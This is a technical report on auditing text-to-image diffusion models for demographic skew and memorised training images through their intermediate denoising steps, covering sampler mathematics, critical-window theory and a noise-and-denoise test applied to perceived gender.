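# Auditing text-to-image diffusion models for demographic bias and memorised training data through their intermediate denoising steps

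## How a diffusion model makes an image, and what an audit asks of it

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written prompt. It does this in a series of denoising steps, each of which removes some of the noise. Stable Diffusion, first released by Stability AI in 2022, is a well-known example. Auditors test these models for faults such as drawing nearly every surgeon as a man or reproducing a photograph from the training data. In the simplest audits, they examine only the finished pictures. Other methods also use the intermediate states from the denoising steps.

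### Adding noise and taking it away

Training begins with real images and spoils them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that showed diffusion could produce high-quality images, mix a training image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (random numbers from a bell curve, one for each value in the image):

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

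The index $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 on a schedule the designer chooses beforehand. At small $t$ the image has a slight grain, and at $t = T$ almost none of it remains. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with the variance of the added noise rising from 0.0001 at the first to 0.02 at the last. This schedule gives an $\bar\alpha_T$ of about 0.00004, so the original image keeps about 0.6% of its strength. The formula can also produce any noise level in a single calculation, so an auditor can use it to add a chosen amount of noise to a finished portrait.

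This forward process involves no learning, but the network learns to undo it. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and outputs a noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Each training step picks an image, a noise level and some noise at random, then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$.

Generation is the reverse process. The model starts from pure noise $x_T$, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it as $t$ counts down to zero. The early denoising steps are near pure noise, so they have the highest $t$ in this notation, though some papers number the steps the other way. A trajectory is the sequence of partly denoised states from one starting noise to one image.

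Ho and colleagues found that large-scale features appeared first along these trajectories and details last. They also froze a partly denoised state and finished it several times with fresh randomness. The resulting faces shared only broad attributes when the frozen state was very noisy, but everything except fine detail when it was nearly clean. Auditing by denoising step grew out of this kind of observation, and later work narrowed the focus to critical windows, which are short ranges of noise levels where a given feature is determined.

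### Latents, seeds and samplers

Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array, the latent, and a decoder that expands it again. With a downsampling factor of 8, one of those they tested, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Noise is added to the latent and removed from it, and the decoder runs once at the end. They wanted to reduce computation, since they estimated that drawing 50,000 samples from an earlier pixel-based model took about five days on one high-end processor. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the network uses at every step. From here on, $x_0$ means a latent.

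The starting noise comes from a seed, a number that fixes the output of the computer's random generator. How much the seed decides depends on the sampler, the rule for moving from one state to the next. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote a whole family of samplers as one update:

$$x_{t-1} = \sigma_t z + c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0,\qquad c_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}$$

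Here $\hat x_0$ is the model's current guess at the finished latent, $z$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it the sampler adds. One choice of $\sigma_t$ gives the random sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero gives the deterministic sampler DDIM, and both work with the same trained weights. Under DDIM the starting latent alone determines the final image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) points out, provided the prompt and settings stay the same. An auditor can therefore run a trajectory twice, change one thing halfway through one run, and attribute any difference in the result to that change. With a random sampler, the auditor must also hold the later random draws fixed.

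Song and colleagues also showed that the sampler can skip most of the steps and produce images 10 to 50 times faster. Images generated from the same starting latent with different numbers of steps shared high-level features but were not identical.

### The clean prediction and guidance

A half-denoised latent is mostly noise, and decoding it shows little. The clean prediction is more useful. It comes from solving the forward formula for $x_0$, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise:

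$$\hat x_0 = \Big(x_t - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big)\Big/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

The clean prediction needs no extra training, since it is mathematically equivalent to noise prediction, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) uses the fact that, for an ideally trained model, the clean prediction is an average over all the clean latents that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by how probable each one is. In the early steps there are many such latents, so the average is blurry, and a face in an early clean prediction does not yet show a particular person. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ also magnifies any error in the first noise prediction roughly 160 times.

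Nearly all text-to-image systems also push the image towards the prompt. The standard method is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they drop the prompt at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it ($\epsilon_c$) and without it ($\epsilon_\emptyset$). At each denoising step the sampler then uses

$$\epsilon_g = \epsilon_\emptyset + g\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\emptyset)$$

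The number $g$ is the guidance scale, and the bracket is the text-conditional noise prediction, the part of the prediction due to the prompt. At $g = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$ instead, where $g = 1 + w$, so different papers can report the same setting with numbers that differ by one. They found that stronger guidance improves image quality but reduces diversity. This matters for bias audits because a demographic mix measured at one guidance scale may not hold at another.

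Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 are rectified-flow models. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) replace the curved mixing schedule with a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network predicts the direction of travel $v = \epsilon - x_0$ instead of the noise, and the clean prediction becomes $x_t - t\,v$. A perfectly straight path would need only one step, but learned paths bend, so in practice the models still take many. *ConceptAttention* (2025), an interpretability study of these models, calls them diffusion models for convenience, and most of what follows applies to both kinds of model. Step 20 of 50 can mean different amounts of noise in two models, however, so findings about timing have to be stated as noise levels to be compared across models.

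### Three questions that sound alike

Auditors ask three questions about these models: whether the demographic mix of the images is skewed relative to a stated reference, whether the model reproduces particular training images, and whether a specific image the auditor has was in the training data. People confuse these questions because all three concern what a model learned from its training data. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 98 papers, rightly separates the work on bias, which it classes under fairness, from the work on memorisation, which it classes under privacy.

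Suppose a hundred images for "a portrait of a surgeon" show ninety people who look like men, and every face is new. The mix is skewed relative to an even split, though the choice of reference is a problem of its own, and the model has copied nobody. The caption for a film, on the other hand, might produce the same publicity photograph on every seed. Kim and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean near-identical copies of a training image across different seeds. Finding such copies doesn't tell us whether the surgeon portraits are skewed. A holiday snapshot might also be in the training data even though no prompt will ever reproduce it. A membership test should identify it as training data, while a search for reproduced images would miss it.

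If a model generates a near-exact copy of a distinctive photograph, that is strong evidence that it trained on some version of the photograph, though perhaps not the same file the auditor has. Failure to generate a copy is poor evidence that the photograph was absent from the training data.

### What an auditor can get at

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where auditors send queries and see outputs, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients. For diffusion models, control over the sampling run is a useful level of access between the two.

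| Access | Demographic mix | Reproduced training images | Membership of a given image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished images only | Count perceived attributes over many prompts and seeds | Sample repeatedly and look for repeats, or for matches with known images | Weak: a close match suggests membership, no match settles little |
| Stopping, restarting or re-prompting a run | Add noise to a portrait and denoise it; switch prompts midway; read attributes from unfinished images | Compare predictions with and without the prompt in the early steps | Add known noise to the image and measure the prediction error, if the operator accepts outside latents |
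| Full weights | All of the above, and trace a skew to parts of the network | All of the above, and look for the components responsible | All of the above, and use gradients or fine-tuned comparison models |

The access in the middle row also lets an auditor work out the noise prediction. In a deterministic run with a known schedule, two successive latents are enough, because the noise prediction is the only unknown in the update formula. An operator could therefore support most audits of the denoising steps without handing over the weights. However, ordinary commercial interfaces return only the finished picture, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *FAIRFLOW*, a study of stereotypes in newer image models, that deployed systems are mostly accessed through managed interfaces of this kind.

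Access to a model's weights has limits. Downloaded weights can differ from the service that people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, because its results show how the system behaves in practice. The same paper notes that white-box access also typically leaves out the training data. An auditor who has all the weights may therefore still be unable to confirm that a suspicious image was in the training set.

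As of early December 2026, auditors can work on current models. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced downloadable weights for a generator with 5.6 billion parameters, in base and distilled versions. NVIDIA timed the base version at 50 steps and the distilled version at 16. Klein belongs to a family that the full title of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) describes as flow models, so the methods should apply, with the changes that rectified flow requires. The company's interface to Klein serves the distilled version and offers automatic expansion of the user's prompt, and such differences between the weights and the service can change a demographic count. Access also varies within the family. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), from 3 December, announces that the newest model is available through an interface, but that only companies that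 license the weights can get them.

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image-2.1 as open source in September, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026), and Black Forest Labs' October comparison lists Krea 2 as an open model too. Open weights alone do not make a model suitable, because some image generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and have no denoising steps to inspect. An auditor should check the sampling code of Qwen-Image-2.1 or Krea 2 before assuming that these methods fit.

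### Why look inside at all

Auditing intermediate steps is more work than counting finished images. It could save money and time, but the saving matters more in a search for memorised images than in a bias audit. A bias audit with a thousand images for each of a hundred occupations needs 100,000 images, which would cost $900 at Klein's starting price of 0.9 US cents each. A memorisation search with ten seeds for each of a million captions needs ten million images, which would cost $90,000 at the same price. At 1.7 seconds an image, NVIDIA's fastest timing for the 50-step base model, one machine would take more than six months to generate them. If a test that needed only the first of the 50 steps were reliable, it would cut that to about four days.

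A count also doesn't show where a skew comes from. Chen and colleagues ran FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 on pairs of prompts with the same seed, copied the output of a single layer from one run into the other, and measured how far the image moved towards the other prompt's result. A few layers had most of the influence, and steering only those layers, during a limited part of the denoising run, reduced gender and racial skew. Their method mainly locates influence by layer, while audits by denoising step try to locate it by step. In both cases, an intervention can work at a point where the bias did not begin, since the bias may well come from the training data or the text encoder.

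The last reason is that an operator may be able to act before there is an image. Kim and colleagues prove, for idealised predictions, that if the model's training error on a prompt and its image is low enough, the clean prediction made with that prompt will very probably match the training image at the first denoising step. An operator who detected the match could stop the run there. They would then have to change the prompt or the guidance. Changing the seed would help little, because a memorised prompt tends to produce the same image from any starting noise.

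## Why image features are settled in short stretches of denoising

In experiments, image features such as the background or the kind of animal often settle within a short stretch of denoising, called a critical window, even though each step removes only a little noise. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, proved that this happens when the data fall into well-separated groups. Their proof relies on adding noise to a finished image, denoising it again and checking which features survive, which an auditor can also do.

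### Adding noise until a feature disappears

If a model that draws animals produces a picture of a brown cat, we can add a little noise to the picture, let the model denoise it, and get the same brown cat back. If we add a lot of noise, we get an unrelated picture, perhaps of a dog. With an intermediate amount, we may get a cat of any colour, because the noise has erased the colour but not the species. Generation passes through these noise levels from high to low, so the species settles before the colour.

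Li and Chen measure noise with a continuous time $t$, writing $e^{-t}$ in place of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ in the forward formula. At $t = 1$ the image is scaled to 37% of its original strength. Ho and colleagues' 1,000-step schedule ends at about $t = 5$.

The theory treats the data as a mixture of $K$ sub-populations, each made up of similar images and accounting for its own share of the total. It then considers two nested groups of sub-populations, such as brown cats (the initial group) within all cats (the target group). If a random image of a brown cat is noised for time $t$ and then denoised with the full model, which also covers dogs, for which values of $t$ is the result a typical random cat?

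### The theorem

To answer this, Li and Chen need a measure of how much two distributions overlap. They use total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\int|dP-dQ|$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Write $p_t^{\text{init}}$ and $p_t^{\text{target}}$ for the two groups after noising for time $t$, $p_t^i$ for a single noised sub-population, and $\eta$ for a small error tolerance. The two critical times are

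$$T_{\text{lower}}=\inf\{t:\ \mathrm{TV}(p_t^{\text{init}},\,p_t^{\text{target}})\le \eta\}$$

$$T_{\text{upper}}=\sup\{t:\ \mathrm{TV}(p_t^i,\,p_t^j)\ge 1-\eta^2/2\ \text{ for all } i \text{ in the target and } j \text{ outside it}\}$$

$T_{\text{lower}}$ is the time by which noised brown cats have become nearly indistinguishable from noised cats in general. $T_{\text{upper}}$ is the last time at which every kind of cat is still almost perfectly distinguishable from every kind of non-cat. The theorem concerns any $t$ between the two. If $p[\text{init}^{\langle t\rangle}]$ is the distribution of images that come back from the test, then

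$$T_{\text{lower}}\le t\le T_{\text{upper}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{TV}\big(p[\text{init}^{\langle t\rangle}],\,p^{\text{target}}\big)\lesssim C\,\eta$$

In words, the test returns something close to a random member of the target group. The factor $C$ is $\sqrt{\bar W}K^2(R^2+\dots)$, where $\bar W$ is the ratio of the largest sub-population's share to the smallest, $R$ is the largest distance of any sub-population's mean from the origin, and the omitted terms bound the spread of the sub-populations and the size of their scores. The score, $\nabla\ln p_t(x)$, points in the direction in which probability density rises fastest. Multiplying it by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the noise prediction, so the two carry the same information.

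The proof has one part for each critical time. For $T_{\text{lower}}$, it compares two runs of the full model from noise level $t$, one starting from noised brown cats and the other from noised cats of every colour. When $t$ is above $T_{\text{lower}}$, these starting distributions differ by at most $\eta$. Both runs then follow the same procedure, which cannot increase the difference between two distributions, so the results also differ by at most $\eta$.

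It remains to show that noised cats, denoised by the full model, come back as cats. A model of cats alone would return exactly the right distribution. The full model has a different score, and the difference is

$$\nabla\ln p_t^{\text{target}}-\nabla\ln p_t = r_t(x)\,\big(\nabla\ln p_t^{\text{target}}-\nabla\ln p_t^{\text{rest}}\big)$$

where $r_t(x)$ is the probability that the noisy state $x$ came from outside the target group. Below $T_{\text{upper}}$ the cats and the rest barely overlap, so $r_t(x)$ is close to zero for nearly every noised cat. The dogs contribute almost nothing to the score, and the full model behaves like a model of cats. Li and Chen then use Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing random processes, to turn the small difference in scores along the run into a small difference between the final images.

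Li and Chen call the interval from $T_{\text{lower}}$ to $T_{\text{upper}}$ a critical window. This interval is a plateau, a range of noise levels over which the outcome of the test stays the same, and the feature settles between one plateau and the next. This report instead uses "critical window" to mean that transition, as the follow-up paper *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) does.

The 2025 paper also has a much simpler proof. The original theorem requires each sub-population to form a single smooth hump (technically, to be strongly log-concave) and needs several bounds on its score. Li and colleagues drop these requirements and replace the large factor $C$:

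$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p[\text{init}^{\langle t\rangle}],\,p^{\text{target}}\big)\le \eta\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

$W$ is the share of images outside the target group divided by the share inside it, and $T_{\text{upper}}$ now requires a distance of at least $1-\eta^2$ between the target group as a whole and the rest. The guarantee is weakest for small minorities, which matters for demographic audits. With $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.17 for a target group that makes up half the images. If the group makes up a tenth, $W$ is 9 and the bound is 0.74, which guarantees very little. This doesn't mean that the features of small minorities behave differently. For two Gaussian groups, Li and Chen calculate that the threshold for one group falls only very slowly as the other group's share grows.

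### Four clusters on a line

Li and Chen illustrate the theory with four equally common clusters of numbers, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with variance 1. The clusters, labelled 0 to 3 from left to right, form two close pairs that are far apart. The test starts from a point in cluster 1, at −14,900, with $\eta = 0.1$.

The general factor $C$ is useless here, since $K^2R^2$ alone exceeds three billion and a total variation distance can't be more than 1. For Gaussian clusters with unit variance, however, Li and Chen derive sharper formulas:

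$$T_{\text{lower}}=\ln D+\ln\frac1\eta,\qquad T_{\text{upper}}=\ln\Delta-\ln4-\frac12\ln\ln\frac{R^2\sqrt{K\bar W}}{\eta^2\Delta^2}$$

$D$ is the largest distance between a mean in the initial group and a mean in the target group. $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between a mean in the target group and a mean outside it. Here $R$ is 15,100, $K$ is 4 and $\bar W$ is 1. The last column of the table gives the thresholds computed directly from the total variation definitions, without the formulas.

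| Threshold | Target group | Calculation | Formula | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_{\text{upper}}$ | cluster 1 | $\ln 200-\ln 4-\tfrac12\ln\ln 1{,}140{,}050$ | 2.59 | 3.6 |
| $T_{\text{lower}}$ | clusters 0 and 1 | $\ln 200+\ln 10$ | 7.60 | 6.0 |
| $T_{\text{upper}}$ | clusters 0 and 1 | $\ln 29{,}800-\ln 4-\tfrac12\ln\ln 51.4$ | 8.23 | 8.6 |
| $T_{\text{lower}}$ | all four | $\ln 30{,}000+\ln 10$ | 12.61 | 11.0 |

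Up to $t = 2.59$, the test returns only points from cluster 1. Between 7.60 and 8.23 it returns points from clusters 0 and 1 equally, and beyond 12.61 it returns points from all four clusters equally. Li and Chen simulated the test and found that the points landed in clusters consistent with these thresholds.

We can check these numbers using the gap between two clusters. Noising for time $t$ multiplies the gap by $e^{-t}$, while the spread of each cluster stays at 1. At $t = 2.59$, the gap has shrunk from 200 to about 15, and the clusters are still plainly distinct. At $t = 7.60$, it has shrunk to 0.1, which is too small to tell them apart.

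The order reverses during generation. The choice between the left and right pairs settles between $t = 12.61$ and $t = 8.23$, and the choice within a pair settles between $t = 7.60$ and $t = 2.59$. These ranges are conservative because the formulas give only bounds. Under the direct definitions, each transition takes about 2.4 units of $t$, during which the signal strength changes roughly elevenfold.

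A transition of 2.4 units would take up almost half of a practical schedule, which ends near $t = 5$. Such a schedule would also never add enough noise to merge the two pairs of clusters, because they lie so far apart. Li and colleagues show that for two Gaussian groups, the window is located around the logarithm of the distance between them, and its width depends only on the tolerance. The window is therefore short only relative to a long schedule, and whether it is short in a real image model has to be tested by experiment.

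### Coarse features before fine ones

The four clusters form a small hierarchy, with one large division and a smaller one inside each half. Li and Chen extend this to a tree in which the root stands for all the data, each branch for a group with some shared feature, and each leaf for one sub-population. For a given leaf, they prove that there are times $T_1<T_2<\dots<T_k$ such that noising for $T_1$ and then denoising returns the smallest group on the path towards the root, noising for $T_2$ and then denoising returns the next larger one, and so on. Generation runs from high noise to low, so it narrows the sample to successively smaller groups.

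The result needs strong assumptions. The sub-populations must all be equally common Gaussians with the same spread, at the same distance from the origin, and the distance between groups must shrink very steeply with depth. In the proof, the distances at successive levels are roughly $R$, $R/2$, $R/16$ and $R/512$. In this theorem, a "coarse" feature is one that separates groups by a large distance in the space where the diffusion runs. Background and layout plausibly do this in an image latent, because they affect so many of its values. Perceived gender is much harder to classify, because two portraits of men against different backgrounds may lie further apart than a man and a woman against the same one.

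The frequencies in an image offer a simpler explanation for the same order. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) cites earlier work showing that natural images have much more energy in broad patterns than in fine detail, so a small amount of noise hides the detail, while the broad patterns stay visible until more noise is added. This explanation doesn't require the features to fall into groups, but it doesn't explain why a change should be abrupt.

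### Cars in Stable Diffusion 2.1

Li and Chen tested whether this holds for a text-to-image model by generating 250 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompt asked for a brightly coloured car on an empty street, with a black and white background. They used a random sampler with 500 steps, then added between 350 and 490 steps' worth of noise to each picture and denoised it again. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, labelled the pictures before and after. It chose among three options for each feature: city, road or field for the background; big, medium or small for the car's size; and black or white, pale or bright for colour.

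The share of pictures that kept their background label fell by 25% as the noise added to a finished image went from 480 to 490 steps. For size, the share fell by 15% between 470 and 490 steps, and agreement on colour dropped more gradually, between 450 and 470. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so in a 500-step run the background settles within roughly steps 10 to 20, the size within steps 10 to 30, and the colour within steps 30 to 50. All three settle in the first tenth of the run. In a 50-step run with the same spacing, they would settle in the first five steps, and an auditor who saved only every tenth state would miss all three.

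The drops in background and size are too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of a share is at most 3.2 percentage points with 250 pictures. Colour comes after background, which agrees with the theory, although the ranges for background and size overlap too much to rank those two. But the experiment covers only one prompt on one model, and Li and Chen picked the features by looking at the pictures. They measured where the drops occur and did not predict those positions from distances in the latent space, so the result illustrates the theorem without really testing it.

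Agreement can also overstate how much of the original picture survives, because two unrelated pictures often share a label by chance. This happens more often the more the prompt dictates a feature. If 80% of all cars get the label "bright" and the other two labels get 10% each, two unrelated pictures agree 66% of the time. The curve for such a feature can't fall very far, even when the noise has completely erased the original. An auditor should compare each curve with this chance level before concluding that a feature survived. Li and Chen apply the agreement test to perceived gender in portraits, where the chance level also matters, and build a membership test on it.

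### Other explanations of the same jump

Physicists had already noticed that the jump resembles a phase transition, such as a magnet acquiring a direction as it cools. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) compares the sample to a ball in a landscape that changes shape during denoising. At first the landscape has a single valley, and the ball rolls back to the middle after each random nudge. Then the middle rises into a ridge with a valley on either side, and tiny nudges determine which valley the ball enters. Much later nudges can't carry it back over the ridge.

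For the simplest case, two data points at −1 and +1, they calculate that the midpoint between them becomes unstable once the signal exceeds $\sqrt{\sqrt2-1}\approx0.644$ of its full strength. They also tested trained models for five image datasets by skipping the first part of denoising and starting from pure noise at a later step. Image quality barely changed up to a certain starting point and then deteriorated sharply, as one would expect if nothing important happens before the instability. In the trained models' potential, however, pairs of individual images split apart considerably later than this first critical time, so real data seem to have several transitions.

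Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, turned the physical picture into a prediction for real datasets. They call the point at which a run commits to a class "speciation", and estimate its time from

$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S}=1$$

where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. To check this they run a model part of the way, make two copies of the state, and finish each copy with different random noise. Early in denoising the two copies end up in the same class only half the time, which is chance for two classes. Late in denoising they always do.

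Biroli and colleagues trained models on pairs of classes from standard datasets, such as pandas and seashores from ImageNet, and used a classifier to label the generated images. The predicted times ranged from 0.56 for very small ImageNet pictures to 2.05 for pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes. At those times, an image has 57% and 13% of its strength left, respectively. In all five datasets, the change took place around the predicted time. The prediction is only approximate because, as they point out, the 1 on the right-hand side is a convention, and another number of similar size would work as well when $\Lambda$ is large. But for the small ImageNet pictures $\Lambda$ is only 3, and replacing 1 with 2 would move the predicted time from 0.56 to 0.21.

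Their theory includes a second transition, "collapse", which bears on memorisation. After it, the run heads for one particular training image. For Gaussian data with variance $\sigma^2$, $n$ training examples and $d$ dimensions, the collapse time is

$$t_C=\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{n^{2/d}-1}\right)$$

The number of examples needed to delay collapse grows exponentially with $d$. With only 100 dimensions and $\sigma = 1$, lowering $t_C$ to 0.5 takes about nine billion examples. A model with the exact score for its training set would therefore always reproduce training images. Practical models mostly avoid this because the network learns a smoother approximation of that score. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same sequence of regimes in diffusion models for discrete data.

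Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, ran the noise-and-denoise test on a much larger scale, using an ImageNet model that takes no prompt or class label. They compared each original image with its denoised version at different layers of an image classifier, whose first layers respond to local detail and whose last layer gives the class. Across 10,000 images, similarity in the last layer dropped sharply at about half the maximum noising time, while similarity in the first layers declined smoothly.

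Sclocchi and colleagues found that small details of the original image can survive and appear in a different object, even after enough noise has been added to change the image's class. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights. Sclocchi and colleagues reproduce this in a mathematical model where each class is built from parts and each part from smaller parts. They note that it contradicts the remark by Ho and colleagues that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. A demographic label read from a noised and denoised portrait could therefore be misleading, because a surviving detail such as long hair might keep the classifier's label unchanged even though the rest of the face is new.

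These accounts are compatible and differ mainly in what they assume and how much they prove. Raya and Ambrogioni, Biroli and colleagues, and Sclocchi and colleagues all use simple models of data and locate the transition fairly precisely, but the last two rely on approximations from physics rather than a full proof. Li and Chen prove looser bounds for a wider class of data. The differences in experimental method matter more to an auditor, because the experiments use two different tests.

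### Restarting from a saved state

Instead of adding noise, an auditor can restart denoising several times from a saved intermediate state, as Ho and colleagues did with faces. If nine out of ten restarts give a city background, the saved state already largely fixes the background. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, used this method to trace which training images influence a feature, as Li and Chen describe. Biroli and colleagues' copying experiment is a version of the same method.

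Restarting needs the saved trajectory, so it doesn't work on an image someone else supplied. It also needs a random sampler, because under DDIM every restart from the same state gives the same image. The noise-and-denoise test avoids both problems because it adds fresh noise each time.

Under Li and Chen's assumptions, their test and restarting should agree on average, although they expect their test to give lower thresholds because the added noise can itself change a feature. With a perfect score, the standard random sampler exactly reverses the noising process, so a saved state and a freshly noised state have the same relation to the finished image. Running both tests with a random sampler is therefore a useful check for an auditor, because different curves suggest an imperfect score, guidance, or some other departure from the theory.

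When the class of an image is settled depends on the sampler. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares two samplers on a simple example with two classes. With a sampler that adds enough randomness to erase the influence of the starting noise, the class is open until the window and clear after it. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise already determines the class. The noisy states at a given $t$ can have the same overall distribution in both cases, which is why Biroli and colleagues apply their formulas to either kind of sampler. The formulas then describe how much a random state at a given noise level reveals, on its own, about the class. They don't give the moment when a particular DDIM run becomes committed to a class, because that happens when the seed is chosen. Changing the prompt or the guidance during the run can still change the outcome, so the window may remain a good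 place to intervene.

### The assumptions against a real model

The theorem requires groups that hardly overlap. With $\eta = 0.1$, every sub-population in the target group must have a total variation distance of at least 0.995 from every one outside it. If the groups overlap too much, $T_{\text{lower}}$ exceeds $T_{\text{upper}}$ and the theorem gives no range of noise levels. It is still partly useful when the auditor only wants to know how long a feature survives. The initial and target groups are then the same, $T_{\text{lower}}$ is zero, and the theorem gives a noise level up to which, for example, portraits of men are still portraits of men after denoising, but not the level at which the gender mix becomes even.

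*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that doesn't need a sharp cut-off. It tracks the entropy $H(Z\mid X_t)$, the uncertainty about the class $Z$ that remains after seeing the noisy state $X_t$. The class settles where this uncertainty changes fastest, which happens when the classes overlap enough to leave the class uncertain and their scores still point in different directions. For the four clusters on a line, both conditions hold near $t = 5$ for the choice within a pair and near $t = 10$ for the choice between pairs, inside the windows calculated earlier. Handke and colleagues estimated the rate of change in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in an ImageNet model, EDM2-XS, and found that it peaked at the noise levels where recognisable features emerged. They also found that the transition becomes sharper with dimension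 on one common time scale and broader on another. This is largely because the two scales space out the same noise levels differently, which is another reason to report windows as noise levels.

*Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) likewise proposes using the position and width of such peaks as a diagnostic. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, adds that two groups can speciate at a definite noise level even if they have the same average image. The theory may therefore cover more features than the Gaussian examples suggest.

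All the proofs also assume a perfect score. Li and colleagues weaken this assumption by taking $p$ to be the distribution of the model's own images, whatever the training data were. This suits an audit, which is about the model's output, but it still assumes that the sampler exactly reverses the noising of that output. According to the survey, a small error in the score shifts the time of speciation only through its component along the direction in which the groups separate. But errors along such a direction, for example from "man" to "woman", are the ones a bias auditor is looking for. Biroli and colleagues also warn that a network that smooths the score too much in the early steps could produce realistic images in the wrong proportions relative to its training set.

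Guidance is a more serious gap in the theory, since nearly everyone samples text-to-image models with it. The theory describes a model that reverses the noising of one fixed distribution, but guided noise predictions generally don't match the noised versions of any single distribution at every step. $T_{\text{lower}}$ and $T_{\text{upper}}$ then no longer describe the process that makes the picture. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses guided sampling directly and finds that in the first stage guidance pulls runs towards a weighted average of the possible outcomes. In its experiments, strong guidance reduced the overall diversity of the images when applied early and reduced fine variation when applied late. An auditor therefore has to measure the window at the guidance scale users will have, rather than rely on the theory or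 on a measurement at another scale.

The last assumption is that features come in separate kinds, and Li and Chen concede that many don't. A noised picture of an orange car will turn into a red or yellow car well before it turns into a purple one, so the range of noise levels in which the colour settles depends on how finely one divides the colours. Apparent age and skin tone also vary continuously. If an auditor sorts faces into "under 40" and "over 40", those near the boundary will switch labels at low noise and those far from it only at high noise. The resulting curve mixes both groups, and the position of its steepest part depends on where the auditor drew the line as well as on the model.

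## Adding noise to a finished portrait and denoising it again

The noise-and-denoise test can show the noise level at which a portrait loses its perceived gender. Li and Chen tried this in one short preliminary experiment on pictures of laboratory technicians, and there seems to be no published replication on gender or any other demographic attribute. The test produces a curve that is easy to mistake for a measure of bias.

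### The procedure

1. Choose a prompt that leaves gender open and generate $n$ portraits from different seeds.
2. Label each portrait with an attribute classifier and record the share $p$ that it labels male. This is the plain count an ordinary bias audit would report.
3. Pick a noise level $t$ and add that much fresh noise to each portrait's latent.
4. Denoise each one back to a finished image, with the same prompt, guidance scale and sampler as before.
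5. Label the new portraits with the same classifier.
6. Compute the agreement $A(t)$, the share of portraits whose new label matches the old one.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at other noise levels and plot $A(t)$ against $t$.

With no added noise, agreement is 100%. If agreement falls steeply over a short range of noise levels, that range is the critical window for gender. Using a different prompt or guidance scale in step 4 may change the mix of men and women, and the curve would then partly reflect that change.

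### Laboratory technicians in Stable Diffusion 2.1

Li and Chen generated 200 images with the prompt "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician". They used CLIP to score each image against the prompt with ", male" added and with ", female" added, and labelled the image by the higher score. Agreement fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between $t = 80$ and $t = 84$.

The noise scale appears to have 100 steps, which would put the window at about steps 16 to 20 of the denoising process during generation. In the car experiment, background, size and colour all settled in the first tenth of the run, so gender seems to settle later. That would fit the idea that gender is a finer feature, but the two experiments used different prompts.

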